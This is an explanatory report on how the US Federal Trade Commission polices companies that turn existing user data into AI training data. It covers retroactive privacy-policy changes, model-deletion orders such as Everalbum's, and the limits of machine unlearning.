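# American regulators and companies that turn existing user data into AI training data

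## What the FTC can do about the use of personal data

Companies that run online services hold years of messages, photographs, voice recordings and purchase histories that users gave them for other purposes. Many now build artificial intelligence (AI) systems and can reuse this material as training data, the examples from which a model learns. The main federal limit on that reuse in the United States is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, a general consumer protection law that bans unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it against most companies. In February 2024 FTC staff warned that quietly rewriting a privacy policy to allow AI training may violate Section 5. In several settlements, the agency has made companies destroy models that they had trained on improperly obtained data.

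A company's own user data is attractive for training because the company already has it and its competitors do not. The data also tends to resemble the task the model will perform. For a model that drafts email replies, there are few better examples than real emails and the replies people sent, and a record of which suggestions users accepted or deleted shows the developer what users wanted. But users wrote those emails to other people, and the company often collected them under a privacy policy that did not mention AI.

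### Why the job falls to the FTC

American privacy law is sectoral. Congress has passed separate statutes for health records, video rentals, cable subscriptions and various kinds of financial data, but no federal privacy statute covers much of the rest. In 2014, the law professors Solove and Hartzog pointed out in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* that no federal law directly protected the data that merchants such as Amazon collect, and that none focused on much of the data collection by Facebook and Google. In 2025, Angel found in *From Privacy to the Data Economy* that this was still the case.

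This is still true in December 2026. Congress has considered three major privacy bills since 2022, most recently the SECURE Data Act, which House Republicans introduced in April 2026. Each ran into a dispute over whether a national standard should override state privacy laws, some of which are stricter. By late September, a privacy specialist interviewed in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026) put the chance of passage before the end of the year at "vanishingly small". Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections and take control in January 2027. In *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*, Bracy (2026) expects the change to bring more oversight of technology companies. It does not settle the dispute over state laws, since Democrats objected in June to a federal bill that would displace stronger state protections.

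The FTC polices the use of personal data through companies' own privacy policies. Nearly every large company has one, and since the late 1990s the agency has treated breaking a promise in a privacy policy as a deceptive practice. But Section 5 of the FTC Act gives the agency no power over banks, federal credit unions, airlines or common carriers such as telephone companies. The Act also covers only corporations that operate for their own profit or that of their members, which leaves out many charities.

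### The two tests in Section 5

Section 5 does not define deception. The working definition comes from a letter to Congress, the policy statement on deception, in which the FTC (1983) drew three elements out of its past cases:

- A representation, omission or practice must be likely to mislead. The FTC does not have to show that it misled anyone. Silence counts where people need the missing information to avoid a false belief.
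- The FTC judges the practice from the position of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. If a company aims at a particular group, such as children, the standard is a reasonable member of that group. A seller does not answer for every odd misreading (the letter's example is a buyer who thinks all Danish pastry comes from Denmark), but it does answer for a false meaning that reasonable people would take from its words.
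- The matter must be material, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers choose or do. The FTC presumes that express claims are material.

A gym that advertises "cancel any time" while its contract binds members for a year meets all three conditions. Disclosing the one-year term on page four of the contract may not protect the gym, because the FTC recognizes that reasonable people often do not read the fine print.

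The FTC can presume that an express promise in a privacy policy was material, meaning that it mattered to users' choices. This presumption helps the agency because few people read privacy policies, and a company might argue that a promise in one influenced nobody. The FTC also treats materiality and injury as the same thing, so it doesn't have to show separately that users lost money.

Congress defined unfairness by statute in 1994. Under 15 U.S.C. 45(n), as printed in the U.S. Code (2018), the FTC may call a practice unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The agency may consider established public policy as evidence, but not as its main ground. For example, a shop acts unfairly if it charges past customers' stored cards for a service they never ordered,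 even if it never made a false statement. The customers lose money, they could not have prevented the charge, and nobody but the shop gains.

This test is harder to apply to data, because the injury is often a risk of exposure. Andrew Ferguson, who became FTC chairman in January 2025, applied it in a separate opinion on two December 2024 cases against Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla, companies that sold records of where people's phones had been. *FTC Privacy Enforcement in 2026 and Beyond* (Freeman and Bowling, 2026) summarizes his reasoning. Precise location data reveals people's most private affairs, so selling it in a form that buyers can link to an individual poses an obvious risk of substantial injury. People could not avoid a sale they knew nothing about. The benefits of selling identifiable data did not outweigh the harm, because anonymized data is still valuable to advertisers.

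But Ferguson dissented from the claim that sorting people into sensitive categories was unfair in itself, rather than only when it relied on data they had not agreed to share for that use. He also saw no basis for calling indefinite retention unfair. Privacy lawyers Freeman and Bowling observe that Republican commissioners tend to use unfairness more sparingly than deception. The wording of a company's old promises therefore matters for AI training, because the FTC can treat a broken promise as deception but must prove an injury if its case rests on the use of the data alone.

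### From investigation to consent order

An FTC case normally begins in private. Staff can send a company a civil investigative demand, which is a compulsory request for documents, testimony or written answers. The company may ask the commissioners to narrow or cancel the demand. If it refuses to comply, the FTC can ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

If the commissioners find "reason to believe" that the company has broken the law, they may issue a complaint setting out the charges. The company can then settle by signing a consent agreement, in which it accepts an order, gives up its right to appeal and admits no liability (FTC, 2025). The agency publishes the proposed order for public comment, usually for 30 days, and then decides whether to make it final. The two sides often negotiate the terms before the complaint appears, and the FTC then announces the complaint and proposed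 order together.

If a company instead contests the complaint, the case goes before an administrative law judge, a hearing officer within the agency, in a proceeding much like a trial. Either side can appeal the judge's decision to the commissioners, who issued the complaint. The company can take the case to a federal court of appeals only after that, and the court must accept the commissioners' findings of fact if evidence supports them. The FTC can also skip this process and ask a federal district court for an injunction.

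These rules partly explain why nearly every privacy case settles. A company that litigates faces years of legal fees and publicity and may still end up under an order. If it settles, it admits nothing and normally pays no penalty for a first violation of Section 5. For the agency, a settlement saves staff time and avoids the risk that a court will reject its reading of the law.

Companies that settle with the FTC accept a long period of supervision. In January 2026 the FTC finalized a consent order against General Motors and its subsidiary OnStar, which it had accused of collecting and selling drivers' location and driving behavior data without adequate notice or consent. The order lasts 20 years. It bars the companies from sharing consumer data with consumer reporting agencies for the first five years. They must also obtain users' affirmative express consent, a clear act of agreement after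 a separate and prominent disclosure, before they collect or share location and driving data.

Solove and Hartzog argue that the FTC's privacy settlements have come to function as a kind of common law, the body of rules that judges build up case by case. They found almost no court decisions from more than fifteen years of enforcement, but companies' lawyers study each new settlement for signs of what the agency will accept, and over time the terms have grown specific enough to resemble rules. Critics reply that the FTC acts arbitrarily and gives companies little guidance.

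The comparison between FTC settlements and common law is persuasive as a description of how companies behave, but it overstates the settlements' legal force. A settlement records what one company agreed to, without a court ruling on whether the FTC's theory was right. If a company chose to litigate over AI training, the FTC would have few judicial precedents to rely on.

### Penalties and refunds

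The FTC has limited power to fine companies. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *What can you buy for $51,744*, the agency normally cannot obtain a civil penalty, a fine paid to the government, for an unfair or deceptive practice alone. It can seek one when a company violates an FTC rule or an existing order.

The maximum civil penalty is currently $53,088 per violation (eCFR, *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts*, 2025). The FTC (2025) raised it from $51,744 in January 2025. The maximum normally rises with inflation each year, but a government shutdown prevented officials from producing the October 2025 price data that the formula requires, so Vought (2026) told agencies in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* to keep the 2025 amounts.

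Each day that a company keeps disobeying an order counts as a separate violation, so a single breach that lasts a year could cost it up to about $19.4 million. That is a modest sum for the largest technology companies, although a case with several breaches multiplies it.

Children's data is the important exception to the rule about first violations. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) covers operators of commercial websites and online services that are aimed at children under 13, and operators who know they are collecting personal data from such a child. Operators must notify parents and obtain verifiable parental consent before they collect, use or disclose the data. Congress made COPPA violations subject to the same penalties as violations of FTC rules, so a company can owe up to $53,088 per violation without an earlier order against it.

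Civil penalties do not compensate users. To compensate them, the FTC long relied on Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it ask a federal court for an injunction. The agency used the same lawsuits to obtain refunds for consumers and disgorgement, the surrender of money that a defendant made from the violation. In 2021, the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, a payday loan case, that Section 13(b) does not authorize either monetary remedy.

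The FTC can still seek money for consumers under Section 19 of the act, but the process is slower. It must first win a final administrative order, wait for any appeals to finish, and then sue in district court and show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Many privacy violations would be hard to describe that way. Companies can still agree to pay in a settlement, as the antivirus firm Avast did in 2024 when the FTC accused it of selling customers' browsing histories. Of the $16.5 million settlement, $15.3 million went to 103,152 people, or about $148 each.

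Freeman and Bowling connect the FTC's loss of monetary relief under Section 13(b) to its growing interest in model deletion, which they think could cost a business more in the long run than a payment. In May 2026, they said it was unclear whether the FTC under Ferguson would continue the policy.

### Which documents bind a company

Statements about "what the FTC requires" can refer to documents of very different force.

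| Document | Who issues it | Whom it binds | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff guidance | FTC employees | Nobody | Nothing by itself; the FTC must still prove that the conduct broke a law or rule |
| Consent order | The commissioners, with the company's agreement | The company that signed it | Up to $53,088 per violation |
| FTC rule on unfair or deceptive practices | The commissioners, after a public procedure | Every company within the rule's scope | Up to $53,088 per violation if the company knew, or should have known, that the rule barred its conduct; possible redress for consumers |
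| Section 5 | Congress | Every company under the FTC's authority | An order to stop; normally no penalty for a first violation |
| COPPA | Congress | Online services that fall within its scope | Up to $53,088 per violation, including the first |

The February 2024 warning about privacy policies is staff guidance, a type of document that Angel describes as an informal communication explaining the agency's policies and priorities. Such guidance is easy to withdraw. Freeman and Bowling report that under Ferguson the FTC has withdrawn much of the guidance that earlier leaders issued through its business blog.

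When the FTC wins a contested administrative case, it can later seek penalties from other companies that knowingly engage in the same practice. Congress excluded consent orders from that provision in 1994. The General Motors consent order therefore gives other carmakers a good idea of what the FTC objects to, but the agency cannot fine them for ignoring it.

A rule would close this gap, since it would bind a whole industry and carry penalties from the first violation. But Congress has set a demanding procedure for rules on unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC must have reason to believe that the practice is prevalent, and it must offer hearings where interested parties can, within limits, cross-examine witnesses. In 2022 the agency took an early step toward a general rule on what it called commercial surveillance and data security. According to Angel, the effort appears defunct, which leaves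 the agency to pursue most misuse of personal data one company at a time.

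## Why quietly changing the terms can break the law

A company can usually change its privacy policy at any time, but it cannot safely assume that the new version applies to data users provided under the old one. FTC staff addressed this problem in a February 13, 2024 blog post, *AI (and other) Companies*.

### What FTC staff wrote in early 2024

FTC staff warned that it "may be unfair or deceptive" for a company to loosen its data practices, for example by starting to use data for AI training, and to tell users only through "a surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms or privacy policy. The warning applies when a company uses data it already holds in ways that go beyond what it promised, without openly telling users.

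Staff did not say that training on user data is itself illegal. They also did not explain how prominent a notice must be, or whether users must agree to a change or only have a chance to object. The legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2024) concluded that just updating a privacy policy, long the standard practice, may not be enough.

In a firmer sentence of the post, staff wrote that a business that collects data under one set of commitments "cannot then unilaterally renege" on them. They reasoned that because users may find it hard to switch services, a company could attract them with strong privacy promises and drop those promises later.

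A month earlier, on January 9, FTC staff had published a post about companies that host AI models and sell access to them. If an online shop builds its customer service chatbot on such a model, for example, the company hosting the model receives the questions that shoppers type. Staff wrote that a hosting company that has promised not to train on customers' data must keep that promise wherever it made it, including in terms of service, advertisements and marketplace listings, and may not use "workarounds" to avoid it.

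The January post is more specific about consent than the February one. Staff wrote that a company risks breaking the law if it uses consumer data for a new purpose without clear and conspicuous notice and affirmative express consent. They added that a host may also violate the ban on unfair methods of competition if it takes commercially valuable information from its business customers.

### How the rule applies over time

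Suppose the company behind a note-taking app promises in 2022 that it will only store and sync users' notes. In 2025 it rewrites its policy to allow AI training, posts the new version without comment, and trains a model on every note it holds.

If the company had trained the model before changing its policy, the FTC would have a simple deception case, because the training would have contradicted the policy in force at the time. Changing the policy first makes the company's current statement accurate, but it does not cancel the promise under which people wrote their notes in 2022. The FTC can still argue that this promise turned out to be false. If the company also promised to tell users about important changes but only replaced the text on its website, the FTC can add a separate deception charge.

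Applying the new policy to the old notes can be unfair. Users could not reasonably have avoided this, since they had already handed over the notes and did not know the terms had changed. The FTC would still have to show that the injury was substantial and that benefits did not outweigh it.

Notes that people write after the change are a different case. Someone who joins in 2026 can read the new policy before signing up, and the company never promised that person anything else. To challenge training on a new user's notes, the FTC would have to show that the company hid or misdescribed the new use, for example by burying it in fine print. The FTC would have a better argument about existing users, who may keep writing notes believing that the 2022 promise still holds.

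### The Gateway Learning and 1Health settlements

FTC staff relied on two earlier cases in the February post. Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programs, told parents on its website that it did not sell, rent or loan their personal information without explicit consent, and promised never to give anyone information about children under 13. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Gateway Learning Corp* (2004), the company began renting customer data to marketers in April 2003. The data included names, addresses, phone numbers, purchase histories, and the age range and gender of customers' children.

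On June 20, 2003, Gateway posted a new policy that allowed it to share data with "reputable companies". It did not point out the change, and it kept renting out the data of people who had signed up under the old policy. It suspended the rentals about ten days later, after earning roughly $4,608.

The FTC alleged deception because the rentals contradicted Gateway's promises about sharing, and because Gateway had not notified customers of material changes as it had promised. It also alleged unfairness because Gateway applied the new policy to data it had collected earlier. In its *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2004), the agency named a modest injury, unwanted mail and telemarketing calls.

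In the settlement, Gateway gave up the $4,608 and agreed to get opt-in consent before sharing any data it had collected before June 20, 2003. The FTC order also required opt-in consent before Gateway applied any later material policy change to data it already held. That was stricter than Gateway's own policy, which had promised customers only a chance to opt out. Howard Beales, then head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said, "You can change the rules but not after the game has been played." Gateway could still apply a new policy to data it collected afterwards.

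The genetic testing company 1Health, formerly called Vitagene, sold DNA kits and health reports. Until April 2020, its privacy policy allowed it to share personal information only in narrow circumstances, such as sending it to a customer's doctor or a testing laboratory. It then published new policies that let it share the data with supermarket chains, supplement makers and others, including for those companies' own purposes. The new policies also applied to people who had bought kits years before, and 1Health posted the text without otherwise notifying them.

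In its complaint, *In the Matter of 1Health.io Inc*, the FTC charged that this was unfair. Two of its allegations matter for companies that want to train AI on old data:

- The old policy reserved the right to make changes at any time, and it treated continued use of the service as agreement to them. The FTC brought the charge anyway.
- 1Health had not yet shared any data under the new policies. The FTC objected that it could start at any time without further notice, and that exposure of genetic data could lead to discrimination or to economic or reputational harm.

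The FTC's case against 1Health went further than its Gateway case because the agency acted before the company had used the data in the new way. The law firm WilmerHale, in *FTC Announces Enforcement Action Against 1Health.io for Inadequate Protection of Genetic Data* (2023), saw the unfairness charge as an expansion of the FTC's authority, because the agency had historically treated retroactive changes as deception. However, the Gateway complaint had already included an unfairness charge of this kind.

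1Health paid $75,000 in a settlement that also resolved charges over exposed health records and other broken promises. Under the FTC order, the company may not share health data with third parties without affirmative express consent, which it must request separately from its privacy policy or terms of service. Merely closing a notice does not count as consent, nor does agreeing through an interface that substantially impairs free choice.

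Both cases concerned sharing data with outsiders, and neither involved AI training. This difference matters most for the unfairness test, because a company can train a model without giving the data to anyone else. The FTC could not then simply point to harms like junk mail or a supermarket learning about someone's DNA. The injury would be fairly clear if the model repeated a private message to a stranger, but much harder to find if the company used the same message to improve a spam filter. The deception theory applies to AI training more easily, because a company can break a promise about how it uses data without sharing the data.

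### How LinkedIn and Anthropic changed their terms

LinkedIn, Microsoft's professional network, trained generative AI on members' data before updating its terms to say so. 404 Media's *LinkedIn Is Training AI on User Data* first reported this on September 18, 2024, after members noticed a new setting. LinkedIn revised its privacy policy the same day. It had previously told members that it used their data to "provide, support, personalize and develop our Services", and it added that it might develop and train AI models.

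In August 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude chatbot, announced updated terms for its free, Pro and Max plans. Until then, it had trained on chats only if users opted in, according to *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025). Anthropic said in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* that it would also keep users' data for five years, instead of 30 days, if they allowed training.

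| | LinkedIn, September 2024 | Anthropic, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | No specific notice before training began | An email and a pop-up before the deadline to choose |
| Default setting | Training on | Training on |
| Old data | LinkedIn did not specify when it had started using members' data | Old chats excluded unless the user resumes them |
| Way to refuse | A switch in the account's data privacy settings | A switch in the pop-up, and later in the privacy settings |
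| Effect of refusing later | Does not undo past training | Does not undo past training |

LinkedIn's change is much closer to what FTC staff described. Brice (2024) reported in *LinkedIn, Facebook, and Instagram are hoovering up your data* that the company had opted in hundreds of millions of members without specifically telling them. Its policy had also promised notice of material changes before they took effect, so that members could review them and close their accounts if they objected. If the AI change was material, LinkedIn broke that promise by posting it after training had begun, much as Gateway broke its own.

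Advance notice was clearly possible. LinkedIn at first excluded members in the European Union, the United Kingdom, Canada and several other places from AI training. A year later, it told members in Iceland that it would begin training on their data on November 3, 2025. In September, the public information site Ísland.is urged them to check their settings before that date (*LinkedIn begins training its artificial intelligence model on users personal data*, 2025).

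In January 2025, LinkedIn user Alessandro De La Torre sued the company on behalf of its Premium customers. He alleged in *De La Torre v. LinkedIn Corporation* (2025) that LinkedIn had disclosed customers' private messages to third parties for AI training. He sought $1,000 per person under the Stored Communications Act, a federal law on the privacy of electronic messages. Silicon Republic reported that he also asked the court to make LinkedIn delete the models trained on those messages.

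De La Torre withdrew the case nine days later. One of his lawyers said LinkedIn had shown them evidence that it did not use private messages for training, according to Insurance Journal's *LinkedIn Lawsuit Over Use of Customer Data for AI Models Is Dismissed* (2025). The withdrawal ended the claim about messages, but no court decided whether LinkedIn could lawfully train on posts and profile data under its old policy. He dropped the case without prejudice, so he could file it again.

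Anthropic largely avoided the retroactivity problem by excluding old chats from training. However, if a user resumes a chat that began under the old terms, that chat becomes available for training. Anthropic disclosed this in its announcement, but a user who reopens an old chat may not remember it.

Critics of Anthropic's change questioned the quality of users' consent. Existing users had to make a choice by October 8, 2025 to keep using Claude. The Decoder called the pop-up a dark pattern, a design that steers people toward a choice, because it paired a prominent "Accept" button with a small training switch that was already on. Stanford CIS's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* described the change as "quiet", which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic notifying users by email and pop-up.

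Anthropic's pop-up would meet part of the consent standard in the 1Health order, since it showed users the choice outside the policy itself. It is doubtful that a switch that is already on shows "unambiguous" agreement. But that standard binds only 1Health, and the FTC has less reason to demand it when a company applies new terms to new data.

### When the original promise was vague

Many companies told users that they would use data "to improve our services" or something similar, and never promised not to train AI on it. They can argue that this wording always covered training and that a later mention of AI only clarifies an existing permission. If so, the company has broken no promise and has no material change to announce.

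The video-call company Zoom revised its terms in 2023. Katie Gardner, a partner at the law firm Gunderson Dettmer, told VentureBeat that if Zoom made the change quietly, it was probably because the company was only stating more explicitly a right it already had. She agreed that companies must notify users of material changes if they want those changes to be enforceable.

Whether the wording covers AI training depends partly on whose services the model improves. LinkedIn could plausibly say that a tool for helping members write posts improves LinkedIn, but the setting it introduced in 2024 also let its "affiliates", which include Microsoft, train models on members' data. De La Torre's lawyers relied on a separate agreement for Premium customers that limited LinkedIn to "providing, supporting and improving LinkedIn's services". They argued that no reasonable person would read this as permission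 to train other companies' models.

The FTC could also look beyond the privacy policy. A company with a vague policy may have made specific promises on its home page or in its advertising, and staff treated those promises as equally binding in the January post. 1Health's old policy allowed some sharing to "improve" its services, but its website told customers, "Your health information is yours, and yours only."

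Even if a company made no specific promise, the FTC can base a case on what it left out. In the January post, FTC staff wrote that failing to disclose how a company uses customers' data can be as serious as a false statement if the missing fact would affect whether people buy the product. A general phrase in a policy probably tells users very little. VentureBeat cites a 2017 Deloitte survey in which 91% of 2,000 US consumers accepted legal terms without reading them.

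The omission argument is strongest for data that a company collects after it has decided to train AI and before it tells anyone. It is weaker for older data, because a company that had no plans for generative AI in 2015 had none to disclose to the people who signed up that year.

An unfairness charge avoids this problem because it does not require a false or missing statement. But in both Gateway and 1Health, the FTC tied the unfairness charge to privacy assurances the company gave when it collected the data, so it did not have to show that a new use was unfair to people who had received only a vague promise. The objection is therefore serious, since a company that always kept its wording broad could force the FTC to prove an injury that neither settlement addressed.

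### Where the posts stand now

Staff wrote both posts while Lina Khan chaired the FTC. In March 2025, after Andrew Ferguson took over, the agency deleted more than 300 posts from its website, most from Khan's time, as Gizmodo reported in *FTC Disappears Lina Khan's Thoughts on AI*. The FTC removed at least three more posts about AI in August and September, including one titled "AI and the Risk of Consumer Harm".

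The February 2024 post was still on the FTC's website on May 30, 2026, and the January post was still there on July 11. The current leadership may have left them up without endorsing them. Deleting them would not change the law, because the argument against retroactive changes rests on Section 5. The FTC first used that argument in the Gateway case, which all five commissioners voted to settle in 2004.

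## How orders to delete AI models work

If a company trains a model on data it should not have used, it still has the model after deleting the data. The FTC's remedy is model deletion, also called algorithmic disgorgement, which requires the company to destroy the model too. The FTC used this remedy in its 2021 consent order against Everalbum, a photo storage company in San Francisco.

### The Everalbum order

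Everalbum ran an app called Ever, which about 12 million people installed. In February 2017 it added a feature that grouped photos by the faces in them, and switched it on for every user of the mobile app. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, the company then began developing its own face recognition technology. Between September 2017 and August 2019 it compiled four training datasets, combining millions of faces from users' photos with faces from public datasets. It discarded the technology it trained on the first two. It used the technology it trained on the fourth in the app and in face recognition services it sold to businesses under the name Paravision.

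The FTC brought two deception counts against Everalbum, neither of them for training on users' photos as such. The first concerned a help article implying that face recognition ran only if users turned it on, although users in most places could not turn it off until April 2019. The second concerned Everalbum's statement that deactivating an account would delete the user's photos, which it in fact kept until at least October 2019.

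The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* required Everalbum to delete three kinds of material, including face embeddings, which are strings of numbers that software compares to check whether two photos show the same face.

| Material | Whose data | Deadline after the order |
|---|---|---|
| Photos and videos | Users who had asked to deactivate their accounts | 30 days |
| Face embeddings | Users who had not expressly consented to them | 90 days |
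| Models and algorithms | Any user of the Ever mobile app | 90 days |

The order defines "Affected Work Product" as the models and algorithms that Everalbum developed "in whole or in part" using biometric information from the app's users. Biometric information includes pictures of people's faces, so a model developed using ordinary photos of faces meets the definition.

This definition has no exception for consent. Everalbum had limited its fourth dataset to users who turned on face recognition or clicked "Yes" in a pop-up, but the order also covers models trained on their photos. This may be because Everalbum asked in the pop-up whether Ever should use face recognition to create albums of users and their friends, without mentioning a product for other businesses.

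After each deletion, Everalbum had to send the FTC a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, confirming that it had destroyed the material. The order did not require an outside expert to verify this. The FTC can demand more sworn reports and records, but it depends heavily on the company to identify every model the order covers.

The order also has a legal-hold exception, which let Everalbum keep material that a court, a government agency or another legal duty required it to preserve, such as evidence in a pending lawsuit. Everalbum had to tell the FTC what it was keeping and why, and confirm deletion within 30 days after the duty ended. Without this exception, the company might have had to destroy a model that a user needed as evidence against it.

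For future training, Everalbum had to obtain affirmative express consent before using anyone's biometric information to create face embeddings or develop a face recognition model. It also had to disclose every purpose for which it would use the information, separately from its privacy policy and terms of use. This duty did not apply to products it offered only outside the United States.

Rohit Chopra, then one of the five FTC commissioners, justified the remedy in the *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2021) by writing that Everalbum had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception". In 2019, over his dissent, the FTC had let Google and YouTube keep algorithms that they had improved with illegally obtained children's data, and had let Facebook keep its face recognition technology. Chopra called the Everalbum order "an important course correction" but regretted that Everalbum paid no penalty.

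### What the order cost the company

Everalbum renamed itself Paravision in September 2021. In a 2022 compliance report, Paravision wrote that it had closed the Ever app on September 30, 2020, about seven months before the order became final. It also wrote that it had not trained the technology it was selling on any data from the app, and that it had filed its deletion statements on time. It said its training images now came from public datasets, consenting employees and outside suppliers contractually required to obtain consent.

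That account seems to conflict with the FTC's allegation that Everalbum built its commercial services with technology trained on users' photos. Both can be true if the company replaced its models after August 2019, but the report does not give the date of the replacement. If the replacement came before the order, the FTC made Paravision destroy models that the company had already stopped selling.

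Paravision reported that its technology ranked among the best in federal accuracy tests. This evidence comes from the company, but it suggests that a business can survive model deletion if it finds other training data.

### Kurbo, Rite Aid and other deletion orders

In February 2022, the government sued WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo over Kurbo's weight management app for children as young as eight. The Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2022) contains a single count, under the children's privacy law COPPA. It alleges that the companies failed to notify parents properly or obtain their consent, and kept children's data longer than necessary. At least 18,600 users had entered an age under 13.

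The companies paid $1.5 million and agreed to destroy any models they had developed wholly or partly with children's data from the app. This was the first COPPA case in which the FTC obtained model deletion, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time*. But the government had not alleged that the companies misused a model or even trained one.

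Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) objected that the FTC was penalizing a possible second use of the data that was not part of its case. This is a fair criticism of the complaint, but the model-deletion clause had little effect on the companies if they had built no models. If they had built some, they had probably used children's data without the parental consent that COPPA requires for use as well as collection.

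The pharmacy chain Rite Aid settled FTC charges in December 2023 over its use of face recognition. The FTC said Rite Aid ran the technology in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. According to the agency, the system produced thousands of false matches, and employees followed customers, searched them or accused them in front of their families. The FTC charged that Rite Aid had unfairly failed to take reasonable steps to prevent this, such as testing the system's accuracy.

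Rite Aid agreed not to use face recognition for surveillance for five years. It also had to delete the images and any algorithms or other products developed from them, and instruct third parties to do the same. The third-party requirement was useful because outside companies had helped Rite Aid build the image database. But those companies had not signed the settlement, and an instruction from Rite Aid is weaker than an order against them.

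The Kurbo, Rite Aid and Everalbum cases did not involve companies quietly changing their terms. Kurbo lacked valid parental consent from the start, Rite Aid's use of its system harmed people, and Everalbum's statements were already false when it made them.

The FTC has also used this remedy in other settings. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had deceptively harvested Facebook users' data, to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from it. In 2023 the classroom platform Edmodo agreed to delete models it had built with children's data without proper consent. The same year, the FTC accused Ring, Amazon's home camera company, of training algorithms on customers' videos without consent, and Ring agreed to delete models derived from videos its staff had unlawfully reviewed.

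The Ring case comes closest to AI training on private material. But the FTC would have to extend the remedy to a new kind of case to use it against a company that rewrote its policy and then trained on old data.

### OkCupid and Clarifai

In March 2026 the FTC settled a case about AI training without requiring model deletion. The case involved the dating site OkCupid, whose founders were investors in the AI company Clarifai. In September 2014, Clarifai's chief executive emailed one of the founders to ask for user photos. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief*, OkCupid handed over nearly three million photos, along with demographic and location data, without a contract or any limits on their use.

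OkCupid's privacy policy allowed it to share data with service providers, business partners and related companies, or with others if users first had a chance to opt out. Clarifai, which received OkCupid's data, fit none of these categories, and OkCupid didn't tell users about the transfer. The FTC brought one count of deception, for breaking the policy rather than changing it. It also alleged that OkCupid and its parent's companies spent years concealing the transfer.

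For 20 years, the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) bars OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas from misrepresenting their privacy practices. It does not require them to pay anything or require anyone to delete photos or models. Clarifai is not a party to the order, and the FTC did not accuse it of wrongdoing.

Clarifai deleted the data anyway and certified this to the FTC on April 7, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). On April 16 it told the office of Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, that it had also deleted any models trained on the data. Trahan welcomed this but said the FTC "should have never settled for less in the first place". An FTC spokesperson called the issue "completely baseless".

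The public evidence that Clarifai deleted its models is weaker than in the Everalbum case, where the order required a sworn statement about the models. Reuters learned of the deletion from Trahan's office, and Clarifai did not answer Reuters' questions about how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) pointed out that derived or licensed versions may survive elsewhere. Clarifai told Trahan's office that it had not shared the data, but this does not rule out that it shared a model.

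The settlement does not show that the FTC has abandoned model deletion under Ferguson. OkCupid did not hold the models, so the FTC could not simply order it to destroy them, as it had ordered Everalbum to do. The FTC could have asked OkCupid to direct Clarifai to delete them, as in the Rite Aid settlement, but without a contract OkCupid had no obvious way to enforce that request. The FTC would have needed a case against Clarifai itself to be sure of reaching the models.

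### What "in part" covers

Suppose a company trains a face recognition model on 1,000,000 photos. It obtained 990,000 of them lawfully, but took the other 10,000 from users after promising not to use their photos this way. An order then requires the company to destroy every model it developed "in whole or in part" with those 10,000 photos, including this one.

The company must delete the whole model, even though 99% of its training data was lawful. It cannot remove only the effect of the other 1%, because during training each photo slightly adjusts many of the same numerical settings, called weights, and later adjustments build on earlier ones.

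The company can keep the 990,000 lawful photos and train a replacement. To do so properly, it must:

- identify the 10,000 photos and remove every copy, including cropped faces and face embeddings;
- start from weights that those photos never influenced, either from scratch or from a version saved before they entered training;
- repeat the later training and testing that turned the old model into a product.

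If the cost of training is proportional to the number of photos, full retraining costs about 99% as much as the original training. The new model may perform about as well as the old one. But if the company's records don't show which photos came from the affected users, it may have to discard many of the lawful photos too.

Models built from the original are harder to classify. Suppose the company had fine-tuned its model for use in airports by training it further on a smaller, lawful set of photos. The airport model would have started with weights shaped partly by the 10,000 photos, so the company probably developed it "in part" with them.

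It is less clear whether a deletion order covers distillation, in which the company trains a new model to imitate the old one's answers, perhaps on entirely lawful photos. The new model is never trained on the 10,000 photos and need not share any weights with the old one. The company could argue that it developed the new product using a model, not the users' data. The FTC could reply that the product still benefits from the broken promise, and Chopra wanted companies to give up such benefits. The Everalbum order does not mention fine-tuned or distilled models, so its text does not settle the question.

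The Everalbum order binds the company, its successors, and people who knowingly act in concert with it. It might not bind a customer that had independently bought a copy of the model.

### Why machine unlearning may not be enough

Machine unlearning methods try to remove the influence of particular training data without retraining the whole model. They could greatly reduce the cost in the photo example, but some work only if the company prepares for them in advance.

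One approach is to divide the training data into groups, train a separate model on each, and combine their answers. If the company had used 50 groups of 20,000 photos and put all the affected photos in one group, it could retrain only that group's model on its 10,000 lawful photos, at about 1% of the original cost. If it had distributed the photos at random, each group would contain about 200 affected photos, and the company would have to retrain all 50 models.

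Other methods adjust the weights of a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the data. These methods are cheaper, but a model can stop revealing information without losing it. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhang, Wang, Li and colleagues took language models that had undergone unlearning and tested them before and after compression, a common way to make models cheaper to run by storing their weights less precisely. With unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's general usefulness, the models retained on average 21% of the targeted knowledge before compression and 83% after.

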